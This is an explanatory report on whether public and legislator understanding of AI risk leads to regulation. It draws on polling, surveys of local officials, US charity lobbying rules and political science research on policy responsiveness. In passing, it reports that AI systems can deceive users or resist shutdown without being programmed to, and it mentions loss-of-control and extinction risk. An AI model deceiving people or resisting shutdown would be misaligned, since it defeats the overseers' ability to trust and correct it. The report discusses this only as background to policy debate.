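# Public and policymaker understanding of AI risks: its effect on regulation, and what funded information campaigns achieve

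## What does it mean to say that regulation depends on understanding AI risk?

Many people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) believe that voters and officials must first understand its risks. Foundations, companies and governments act on that belief when they pay for briefings, advertising and opinion research. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a problem has to become common knowledge before anyone can address it. García Martínez briefs British legislators for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

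Although the claim sounds plausible, it is hard to test because "understanding" can mean several different states of mind and "regulation" can mean anything from a disclosure requirement to a worldwide ban.

### What AI risk covers

AI risk is the possibility of harm from AI systems. Some harms, such as fraud and fake sexual images of real people, have already happened. Others are forecast, including large-scale job loss, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and AI systems that their operators can no longer control. The most extreme is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. Much of the argument about new laws concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build those models.

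People disagree about which of these dangers deserve attention. In 2023 AI scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate problems. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology points to a different danger, the people who control it. The two camps would therefore disagree about how well a voter understands AI risk if that voter worries about powerful companies but not about extinction.

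### Kinds of understanding

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes having heard of AI from knowing about it, and what people say they know from what they can show in a test. It treats feelings and behaviour as two further categories. In the opinion studies it catalogued, 88 percent of the questions dealt with knowledge and beliefs, 4 percent with emotions and 7 percent with behaviour. The review also warns against inferring political action from an attitude.

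Suppose a legislator has to vote on a bill that would make frontier AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release. She may have heard of the risk but know almost nothing about how AI works. García Martínez found that British parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. If engineers had programmed the behaviour, they could simply remove it. García Martínez also quotes an American advocate who met a member of Congress unaware that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are hard to interpret. A legislator who does not know these things might well support testing without seeing why it is difficult.

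Another legislator, who used to write software, may know how developers train models and how tests can miss faults, but still think the danger is small. Knowing more about AI does not reliably make people more worried about it. According to Dreksler and colleagues, people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, although they can also be more concerned about particular risks or uses.

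Concern differs from salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. The most common way to measure salience, according to the political science site Good Authority, is to ask people to name the most important problem facing their country, though some researchers doubt that the answers predict votes. Political scientists also use the word for the attention an issue gets from important actors, which *Political Ideology and Issue Importance*, an article in Political Research Quarterly, calls contextual salience. The legislator may fear AI but give it only an hour a year because her constituents write to her about hospitals, and then vote with her party.

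A legislator can also put AI at the top of her list for reasons that have little to do with the bill. Leicht expects in *Seductive Salience* that once AI job losses become a political issue, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. Under that pressure, she may vote for the testing bill because it looks tough on AI, without asking what the tests are for.

Understanding can also mean common knowledge, which people have when they know something, know that others know it, and can act on that basis. A legislator might be well informed, worried and ready to prioritize AI, but keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues would think she is a crank. ControlAI met this fear early on, when it wrote a statement about extinction risk for parliamentarians to support. The first staffers and members of Parliament to see it predicted that nobody would put their name to a statement with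 the word "extinction" in it. More than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 lawmakers were behind the campaign. According to García Martínez, the first few names were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50 the supporters began introducing their colleagues.

This is a campaigner's own account, and there is no similar parliament without a campaign to compare it with. A signature also shows only that someone is willing to be named. The signer may be unable to explain the danger and may vote against the next bill. Still, the prediction that nobody would sign was wrong, and common knowledge is supposed to correct such false beliefs about what colleagues think. The Center for AI Safety gathered experts' names in 2023 for the same purpose. Dreksler and colleagues note that climate researchers already compare how many people support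 action with how many people think others do, and they suggest similar work on AI.

Advocates disagree about which of these states is missing. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI's case for a larger budget, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that "awareness is the bottleneck". They say most lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain extinction risk in plain terms. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on strategy, argues instead that the public already fears AI and that only salience is missing. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to complain that a person could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". More information about the danger would not fix that lack of options.

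The disagreement carries over into framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue a message stresses. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, which did better than extinction in their message tests. They reason that these topics will raise AI's salience, and that a mobilised public will then demand rules. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, objects that audiences notice when speakers hide their real worry, and that deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism need quite different remedies from superintelligence. They disagree partly about how to persuade people and partly about what support a law needs, since Trippenbach and colleagues rely on salience and Soares relies on knowledge of one specific danger.

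### Three versions of the claim

Taken literally, García Martínez's sentence means that understanding AI risk is necessary for any regulation of AI. A single binding rule would refute this if it passed while voters and most legislators did not understand the risk. Such a rule is plausible, since legislatures pass many technical measures that few people understand. A defender could reply that somebody understood the risk, even if it was only the aide who drafted the text. That version of the claim is probably true, but it gives no one a reason to inform the public.

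A more careful version of the claim is that understanding is necessary for good regulation. Miotti and colleagues hold this version, despite their talk of a bottleneck. They accept that vague unease about AI can produce policies, but expect those policies to be weak. A ban on superintelligence would require countries to give up economic and military advantages, so they think governments will accept one only if people throughout society are aware of extinction risk in particular. A law that clearly reduced harm, even though the people behind it did not understand the danger, would refute this version. But both sides would first have to agree on what makes a law good. If a good law just means a ban on superintelligence, and only people who share ControlAI's view of the danger would want one, the claim is close to true by definition.

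Leicht objects to the careful version on different grounds. Leicht argues that rules for frontier AI need precision, and that high public attention makes policy volatile and ties it to the public mood about prices or big companies. Leicht would therefore prefer informed officials to reach a compromise while few people are paying attention. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a newsletter piece that supports overriding US state AI laws with a single federal framework, makes a blunter version of the argument. It uses the example of nuclear power, where exaggerated fear held back construction and left countries burning dirtier fuels. The analogy proves little about AI, but it shows that opponents of strict rules share the campaigners' premise that public belief shapes law, and disagree with them about whether the public's beliefs are accurate. Both arguments are compatible with officials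 knowing more, but they count against assuming that more intense public debate leads to better law.

The most modest version of the claim is that understanding is one factor that makes regulation more likely. No single law can refute this, so testing it requires a comparison. Ideally, researchers would inform a randomly chosen group of officials or citizens and compare them with a group they did not inform. If the informed group asked no more questions, sponsored no more bills and voted no differently, across studies large enough to detect a difference, that would count against the claim. Evidence that information made people give up would count against it even more. The size of the effect also matters, because a real effect can be far too small to justify the cost of informing people.

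Some familiar counterexamples do not refute any of the three versions. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay that calls for pressure campaigns, points out that majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013 without a change in the federal ban, and that a plurality has wanted to end the Cuba embargo since 1999. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that a promised AI bill in Britain has stalled despite wide support for a regulator. These cases show that public support is not enough to produce a law. Few campaigners say outright that it is, but a plan that consists only of raising awareness relies on that assumption.

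### Whose understanding matters

Voters have the most influence at the start, when politicians choose which problems to take up. They answer polls, write letters and can vote politicians out of office, but they seldom settle the details of policy. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions largely determine the outcome when an issue gets little public attention.

Legislators can hold hearings, question ministers, propose amendments and vote, and much of what they know when they do so comes from their staff, who read the papers and help decide who gets a meeting. García Martínez reports that British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff to cover every subject before Parliament and every problem in the constituency. One staffer who understands frontier AI may therefore matter more to the testing bill than a thousand voters who understand it.

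In many countries, ministers and agency officials draft the bill. Once it passes, they have to decide which tests count, what result should stop a release, and whether a company has cheated. A legislature can order this work without understanding it, but an agency has to understand it to carry it out. In 2023, most Americans and Britons doubted that regulators understood new technologies well enough, according to *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), though this finding is about trust and doesn't show what regulators actually know.

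Journalists have no formal role in lawmaking, but they help choose which warnings reach everyone else. After an accident, they are often the first to explain what caused it.

These groups also learn from one another. Miotti and colleagues argue that executive branches rarely take bold positions on their own, and respond to colleagues, news coverage, legislators and the expected results of elections. If so, informing one group may work mainly through its influence on another, and a researcher who measures only the people who were briefed could miss the effect.

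### Kinds of information campaign

Public education informs a general audience about a risk, while a briefing informs an official, usually in person. Advocacy means arguing for a position, and lobbying means trying to influence particular legislation. Election spending is meant to change who holds office, often through super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

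Campaigners combine these. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside evaluation, ControlAI ends its briefings with a request for public support and gives citizens tools for writing to politicians. Campaigners also expect different results from different audiences. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone* says that explaining the problem to decision-makers creates allies for treaties and laws, while explaining it to the public makes the threat salient.

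US tax law has to set more exact limits, because donors to charities can deduct their gifts. Chung (2025) sets out the main ones in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. A charity under section 501(c)(3) may lobby a little and may never support or oppose a candidate. Public charities that choose a numerical test may spend 20 percent of their first $500,000 of spending on lobbying without paying tax on it, then falling shares of the rest, up to $1 million a year. Under this test, a charity that spends $2 million in total can put $250,000 into lobbying, including at most $62,500 for appeals to the public. For charities that do not choose the test, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of their work, and the law gives no exact figure. Social welfare groups under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, and may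 campaign in elections if that is not their primary activity.

The legal meaning of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. For charities that use the numerical test, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* counts a conversation with a legislator as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. An appeal to the public counts as lobbying only if it also encourages people to act on that legislation. A group is therefore not lobbying when it gives a legislator a paper on her state's environmental problems that takes no view on any bill or proposal, or when it sends an agency draft rules under a law that has already passed. A pamphlet with a coupon for readers to send their legislators, printed "I support a drug-free America", also falls outside the definition,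 because the phrase does not identify a particular bill. A study that takes sides on a bill is not lobbying if it lays out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion and does not directly urge them to act. Charities that do not use the numerical test have less certainty. Chung notes that courts have sometimes treated general policy appeals as lobbying even when nobody mentioned a bill.

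A charity's researcher can tell a legislator how frontier models fail and why tests miss things, but if the researcher then asks her to vote for a testing bill, the charity is lobbying. Private foundations, which get their money from a few sources, generally owe a 20 percent tax on anything they spend on lobbying. This gives them a financial reason to prefer education and briefings, whatever they believe about how laws get made, so the amount they spend on information is weak evidence that information works.

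## How much do the public and officials know about AI risk?

In late 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted their government to keep it under human control, but fewer than half called the issue very important to their vote. Researchers know much less about how well people understand the risks, because pollsters usually ask what people feel or have heard and rarely ask questions with right answers. There is even less evidence on officials. The most detailed survey covers only local US politicians, and its latest responses are from June 2023.

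### Awareness and knowledge

Nearly all US adults have heard of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 96 percent said they knew at least a little about it (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Forty-eight percent had heard or read a lot about it, up from 26 percent in 2022. That share was 61 percent among people under 30 and 36 percent among those 65 and over. Awareness is lower in much of the world. Across 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34 percent had heard a lot about AI and 14 percent had heard nothing (Pew Research Center 2025).

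These figures measure how much people have heard about AI. Someone who has heard a lot may have heard mostly about students using chatbots to write essays. When Pew asked Americans which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Neither answer shows whether a person knows that developers struggle to explain why their models behave as they do.

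The polling company Ipsos comes a little closer to measuring knowledge by asking people whether they have "a good understanding" of what AI is, a question that Stanford HAI (2026) tracks in its *AI Index Report 2026*. But respondents rate themselves, and some do so more generously than others. In Pew's survey, 55 percent of men and 41 percent of women said they had heard a lot about AI. Men may have come across it more often, or they may be quicker to claim that they have, and we can't tell which from self-ratings.

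A test could measure understanding by asking, for example, whether engineers program a chatbot to deceive its users, the point that surprised British parliamentarians in ControlAI's briefings. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies of attitudes to AI between 2014 and 2023. They still found too little use of validated measures, which are questions checked to confirm that they measure what they are supposed to, and a lack of good tracking studies, which repeat the same questions over several years. There is therefore no reliable figure for the share of the public that understands AI risk, or for how that share has changed since ChatGPT appeared.

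People can worry about something they admit they do not understand. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) polled 1,601 Californians in the summer of 2025. About 72 percent put invasion of privacy among the AI risks that concerned them most, a larger share than for any other risk. Yet only a third agreed that they knew which of their personal information AI systems use or share.

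People who have heard more about AI are not noticeably more worried about it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 39 percent of those who had heard a lot expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 41 percent of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect a positive effect (20 percent versus 13 percent) and less likely to be unsure (8 percent versus 16 percent). Younger and richer people hear more about AI and also differ from everyone else in other ways, so this comparison cannot show how information changes a given person's views. It does suggest that the general news about AI people pick up without any campaign makes their opinions firmer but not more negative.

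### Concern

Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 percent called AI bad for society, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Respondents split 50 percent to 49 on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Klaus and colleagues found a similar gap over work. Half of Californians expected AI to worsen the job market in their area within three years, while three in ten employed adults were concerned that it would take their own job.

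In the same ABC poll, 73 percent of adults saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54 percent that it would increase inequality. Human extinction came last, but 33 percent still rated the risk as high (40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans).

Three years earlier, the share worried about extinction looked far bigger. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, released the poll. Trippenbach and colleagues say that around 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady.

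The 75 percent in 2023 and the 33 percent in 2026 are answers to different questions, so they don't show that fear of extinction more than halved. Somebody can believe that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity and also believe that the risk is not high, so the same person could have been in the majority in both years. Campaigners can accurately quote the first figure and their opponents the second.

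The views of young adults suggest that familiarity with AI does not calm people down. In Pew's survey, 66 percent of Americans under 30 used chatbots, more than in any older group, and 48 percent expected AI to harm society. Among those 65 and over, 23 percent used chatbots and 35 percent expected harm, though many more of this older group were unsure.

European opinion is milder and less settled. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50 percent of people in the United States and 46 percent in Britain think AI already harms society, compared with 35 percent in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 percent were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. According to Stanford HAI, Ipsos found that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage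 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. But YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that majorities in most of nine countries, five of them in the European Union, expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

Asking people about AI before asking whether they trust ministers might change their answers about ministers. Researchers led by Florian Stoeckel surveyed more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, including the UK. People they prompted to think about decisions made by AI then judged human decision-makers more critically, the University of Exeter reported in *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*.

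### Support for regulation

Large majorities of Americans want someone to restrain AI, and already did in 2023. The size of the majority depends on the alternatives the pollster offers, as four polls on the pace of AI show: the one in Axios, one in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Pew's February survey, and a poll by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

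| Source and date of poll | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, July 2023 | Slow down AI development, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Too fast, about right, too slow, or not sure | About two-thirds too fast, one in five about right, 2% too slow |
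| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | Too fast, about right, or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for caution was 16 points lower in the October poll than in the December poll ten months earlier. This is more likely to reflect the answer choices than a change in opinion, because Fox gave people two choices, while AP-NORC also let them say that the pace was about right. Fox also interviewed registered voters and AP-NORC all adults, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

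In a September 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most thought the country needed AI to stay competitive, and more people wanted the government to restrict its development than to promote it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These answers show broad support for controlling AI, but they don't show support for the international ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants, because none of the questions described it.

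Agreement also weakens when pollsters ask who should regulate AI. Fox's respondents were split between the technology industry itself (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). In the 2023 poll, however, 82 percent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The results do not strictly contradict each other, but industry self-regulation was the most popular option in the Fox poll and looks like a fringe view in the 2023 poll.

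Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. That share rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many respondents were probably judging the administration rather than the technical skill of regulators.

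People will also give opinions about things they know nothing about. Pew's 2026 sample included 127 people who had heard and read nothing at all about AI. Half of them were unsure what it would do to society over the next 20 years, but nearly all the others made a prediction, most often a negative one. The group is small, with a margin of error of 10 points. People can also give opinions on policies they know nothing about. Klaus and colleagues found that Californians thought the government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and to publish or provide plans for preventing harm. Two months after the survey ended, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act became law. The answers suggest that residents liked the idea of such rules once a pollster had described them, but do not show that residents had heard of the bill or knew what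 was in it.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to get the public involved in the politics of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

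The foundation's announcement of the survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), had a much more excited tone. Its founder, Sander Volten, said public concern about AI was about to become mainstream. The announcement reported that 60 percent of people were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57 percent about mass unemployment, and that people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. Both accounts can be accurate, since one stresses concern and the other salience. But the foundation exists to mobilise the public, so it has an obvious reason to emphasise concern.

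Sixteen months later, AI had become an election issue in the United States, though not a leading one. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which placed it eleventh of 16 issues. It was one percentage point behind gun policy and three ahead of the environment and climate. The economy came first, with 84 percent. AI ranked ninth among voters who preferred Democratic candidates, with 54 percent, and twelfth among those who preferred Republicans, with 34 percent.

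AI's move from below climate in Seismic's survey to above it in Pew's is weak evidence that concern about AI has risen. Pew surveyed only American voters and asked about their vote in one election. American views of climate are also unusually partisan, with 66 percent of Democratic voters but only 15 percent of Republican voters calling it very important. Measuring change properly would require repeating Seismic's question in the same five countries.

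The November exit polls gave similar results. When CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, they chose the economy first and the state of democracy second. AI influenced voters more through its data centres. These were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), though the cost of living and government corruption were each a major factor for roughly nine in ten. Pew Research Center had already found that 61 percent of voters disliked political leaders who supported building AI data centres near them, while 8 percent liked such leaders. Among Republicans, those who disliked such leaders outnumbered those who liked them by about three to one.

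Opposition to data centres doesn't necessarily show that AI risk is salient to voters. Voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres, but CBS's earlier polling linked the opposition to worries about the local environment and resources. A voter who objects to a data centre because of its water use might accept the same one in another state.

AI ranked higher in a poll that asked about a longer period. In mid-2026 the British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included the development of AI, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The mix of countries may explain part of the contrast with Pew, and the time frame probably explains another part. People who expect AI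 to be a major problem by 2031 can reasonably vote on grocery prices in 2026, and politicians who want their votes will talk about those prices.

### What officials know

The best source on officials is *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew two separate random samples of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It surveyed 524 in April and May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after. PLOS ONE published the results in October 2025, but the answers are now more than three years old.

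The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The second sample had slightly more Republicans, so a change in the party mix cannot explain the increase. The larger rise among Republicans could be chance, because the difference between the parties' changes was not statistically significant. Hatz and colleagues cannot say that ChatGPT caused the overall rise, since they did not survey the same people twice and could not rule out other influences over the same months.

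The researchers found no statistically significant change between 2022 and 2023 in officials' expectations about any of 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050. Each official rated a random selection of the effects. Across both years, 83 percent expected more surveillance, 69 percent more misinformation and 48 percent fewer local jobs, while 62 percent expected more innovation. Answers to a broader question about AI's overall effect up to 2100 did shift, from 35 percent negative to 55 percent, but the researchers also used that question to measure the result of an experiment within the survey, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

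Support for regulation therefore rose by 18 points while beliefs about particular harms stayed roughly the same. One would not expect this pattern if officials had come to support regulation by learning about new dangers. They may have started to take the same harms more seriously, or to expect them sooner, which the questions would not have measured. They may also have noticed that supporting AI regulation had become respectable.

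The survey also asked officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. In the summary of an earlier version of the paper, Hatz and colleagues report that 52 percent felt inadequately informed (54 percent in the main text) and 30 percent felt adequately informed. Most had little reason to study the subject, since 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

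This result does not prove that half of policymakers do not understand AI, because it is a self-rating by local politicians from a time when most of them had barely used a chatbot. A careful official who had read a lot about AI might feel less ready to make decisions about it than a careless one. The survey's list of 17 effects also left out extinction and loss of control, so it provides no evidence on how officials saw the dangers that ControlAI talks about.

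These officials, like the public, had views on policies whether or not they felt informed. About a fifth answered "I don't know" when they rated AI's effect on local inequality or on bias. The questions about specific policies did not offer that answer, so unsure officials had to choose a side or the neutral midpoint. About 72 percent backed regulation to make sure AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". Few politicians would want to oppose that goal, and they could agree with it without knowing how to test a system for safety.

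Other surveys of officials are scarce. Horowitz and Khan, in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, used answers from 690 US local officials in October 2020, but they studied whether to adopt technologies such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. A more recent CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of House and Senate staffers, who draft federal law, found that 57 percent favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules for AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). The word "reasonable" made that option more appealing, and the question measured the aides' preference about who should write the rules, not their knowledge of AI.

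There seems to be no survey of members of Congress or the British Parliament comparable to the one of local officials, even on self-rated knowledge. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who brief them, such as ControlAI's staff, whose impression is that extinction risk is new to most lawmakers. They have held enough meetings for this impression to deserve some weight, but they met only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting and did not test those lawmakers' knowledge.

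## Do laws follow from public understanding and concern?

Laws tend to move in the direction the public wants, probably more so when people care about the issue. But public concern rarely determines what a law says, and officials have written important AI rules that most voters never noticed.

### How opinion reaches policy

Researchers usually test whether governments follow opinion by collecting polls on many proposals and checking which ones became policy. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the relationship as:

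Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

Preferences is the share of people who support a proposal, and Policy records whether the government adopted it. The slope β measures responsiveness, which is how much more likely adoption becomes as support rises. The constant α measures how readily the government acts regardless of public support, and e covers everything else. The equation has no term for understanding, so someone who tells a pollster that AI companies should test their models counts as a supporter whether or not she knows what a test involves.

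Most political scientists who study democracies think β is above zero, and larger for salient issues. Soroka and Wlezien (2012), in *Adding Issues and Institutions*, expect responsiveness to vary with salience and with a country's political institutions. The reasoning is that a politician who defies voters on an issue they care about may lose their votes, but would lose few by defying them on an issue they have forgotten. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* cites work on US states that found policy matches majority opinion more closely on salient issues, though states often have policies that most residents do not want.

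Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* also compares the public to a thermostat. When a government does more about a problem, people ask for less. If AI follows this pattern, a weak first law could reduce voters' demand for a stronger one.

Barabas (2016) reached a less encouraging result in *Democracy's Denominator*, finding that public opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did across hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000. On highly salient issues that drew media coverage, the relationship was negative. His results may differ from others partly because most researchers start with the issues pollsters happened to ask about, while Barabas started with the issues before the government. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this article when they argue that elites decide issues of low salience, but it gives campaigners little reason to expect that raising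 an issue's salience will make the government follow public opinion.

Low public attention seems to favour insiders. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, borrows the phrase "board room politics" for complex issues that the public ignores. Officials and specialists settle these issues among themselves, and the industry they regulate may capture the process.

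A worried and attentive public still needs a proposal to support. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that an issue gets onto the government's agenda when three fairly independent "streams" meet. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) explains these streams and applies them to AI. In the problem stream, people decide that something needs fixing because of accidents, statistics and complaints about existing programmes. In the policy stream, specialists refine proposals until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. The political stream consists of the public mood, the activity of interest groups and who is in government. Advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, try to join the three. An information campaign can help define the problem and may shift the public mood, but it can still fail to produce a law because nobody has drafted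 a workable bill.

### Whose opinions count

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that economic elites and business groups strongly influence US policy, while average citizens have almost no influence of their own. If they are right, informing voters about AI would do little to change the law unless richer people or organised groups came to share the voters' views.

Gilens collected polls on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. He estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether each proposal took effect within four years. Support from any of the groups predicted adoption. But rich and poor Americans mostly want the same things, so Gilens also looked separately at proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Policy on these proposals followed the preferences of the affluent and was almost unrelated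 to what the others wanted. A model that included all the income groups gave similar results.

Enns reanalysed the data and argues that keeping only the disputed proposals produced the first of these results. A reader's comment under Gelman's *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), a blog post that includes an exchange with Enns, illustrates the problem with four invented policies and a government that gives rich and poor equal weight.

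| Invented policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, adoption is more likely when more of the poor approve. A researcher who keeps only policies 2 and 3 would find the same chance of adoption whether 30 or 70 percent of the poor approved, and might conclude that the government ignores the poor.

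In the real data, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were also more likely to pass at any given level of support. These proposals tend to have high support among the affluent and low support among the poor. When Gilens pooled them with the proposals that the poor liked more, the slope of passage against support became flatter for the poor and steeper for the affluent. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two groups shrinks or reverses when the groups are combined.

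Gelman asked whether the correction changes much, since proposals are still more likely to be adopted when the affluent support them more than the poor do. Enns replied that this differs from responsiveness and may not even be an advantage for the affluent. In 1981, for example, 24 percent of the affluent and 12 percent of the poor wanted the United States to supply weapons to Communist China. Most of the affluent opposed the idea, so a better chance of adoption would hardly have benefited them.

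The "affluent" in this data are also not very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Their preferences correlate at 0.94 with those of people in the middle. We therefore cannot use this data to measure the influence of billionaires, which many people would ask about in the case of AI companies.

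Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, had already challenged the claim that Gilens and Page's model could isolate each group's causal influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win*, had found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on more than 90 percent of proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53 percent of the rest. Gilens has a reasonable reply to this kind of figure, which is that people who get what they want only because someone more powerful wants it too have no protection when the two disagree. He made this argument in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, his answer to an earlier article by Enns.

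Enns thinks the preferences of different income groups are too similar in this data to separate their influence. When he treated the public as a single group and added the positions of 43 interest groups, public opinion and the positions of business groups both predicted policy. On comparable scales, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business, and the difference was not statistically significant. Enns says nobody can know whether this is the true model. If it is roughly right, AI campaigners have reason to inform the public, but they should expect determined opposition from business to have a large effect on policy.

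These studies cover only proposals prominent enough for a pollster to ask about. Enns suggests that influence may be less equal earlier, when politicians decide which proposals to consider. Companies that kept a ban on superintelligence from becoming a serious bill would not show up as winners in these studies.

### Who led Congress's attention to AI

Schiff (2024) studied that earlier stage for AI using data from 2017 to 2019: about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of the 115th and 116th US Congresses, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify messages about ethics, innovation and international competition, then counted them by week.

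In a week when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI, or 22 percent more than their average of 6.7. Their tweets about innovation increased by 20 percent. The increases for ethics (13 percent) and competition (4 percent) were not statistically significant.

These figures compare what the public and Congress did in the same week, so they cannot show which moved first. Schiff points out that Congress had a much smaller effect on the public, about 2 percent, but this contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress's handful of weekly tweets varies more in percentage terms than the public's 31,000. The same correlation therefore produces a larger percentage effect on Congress. The two relationships had about the same statistical significance.

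Schiff's second model provides better evidence. It used each group's activity in the previous two weeks to predict what the other groups did next. Public attention still predicted Congress's later attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not to ethics or competition. Past public attention explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention, and Congress's attention did not predict the public's.

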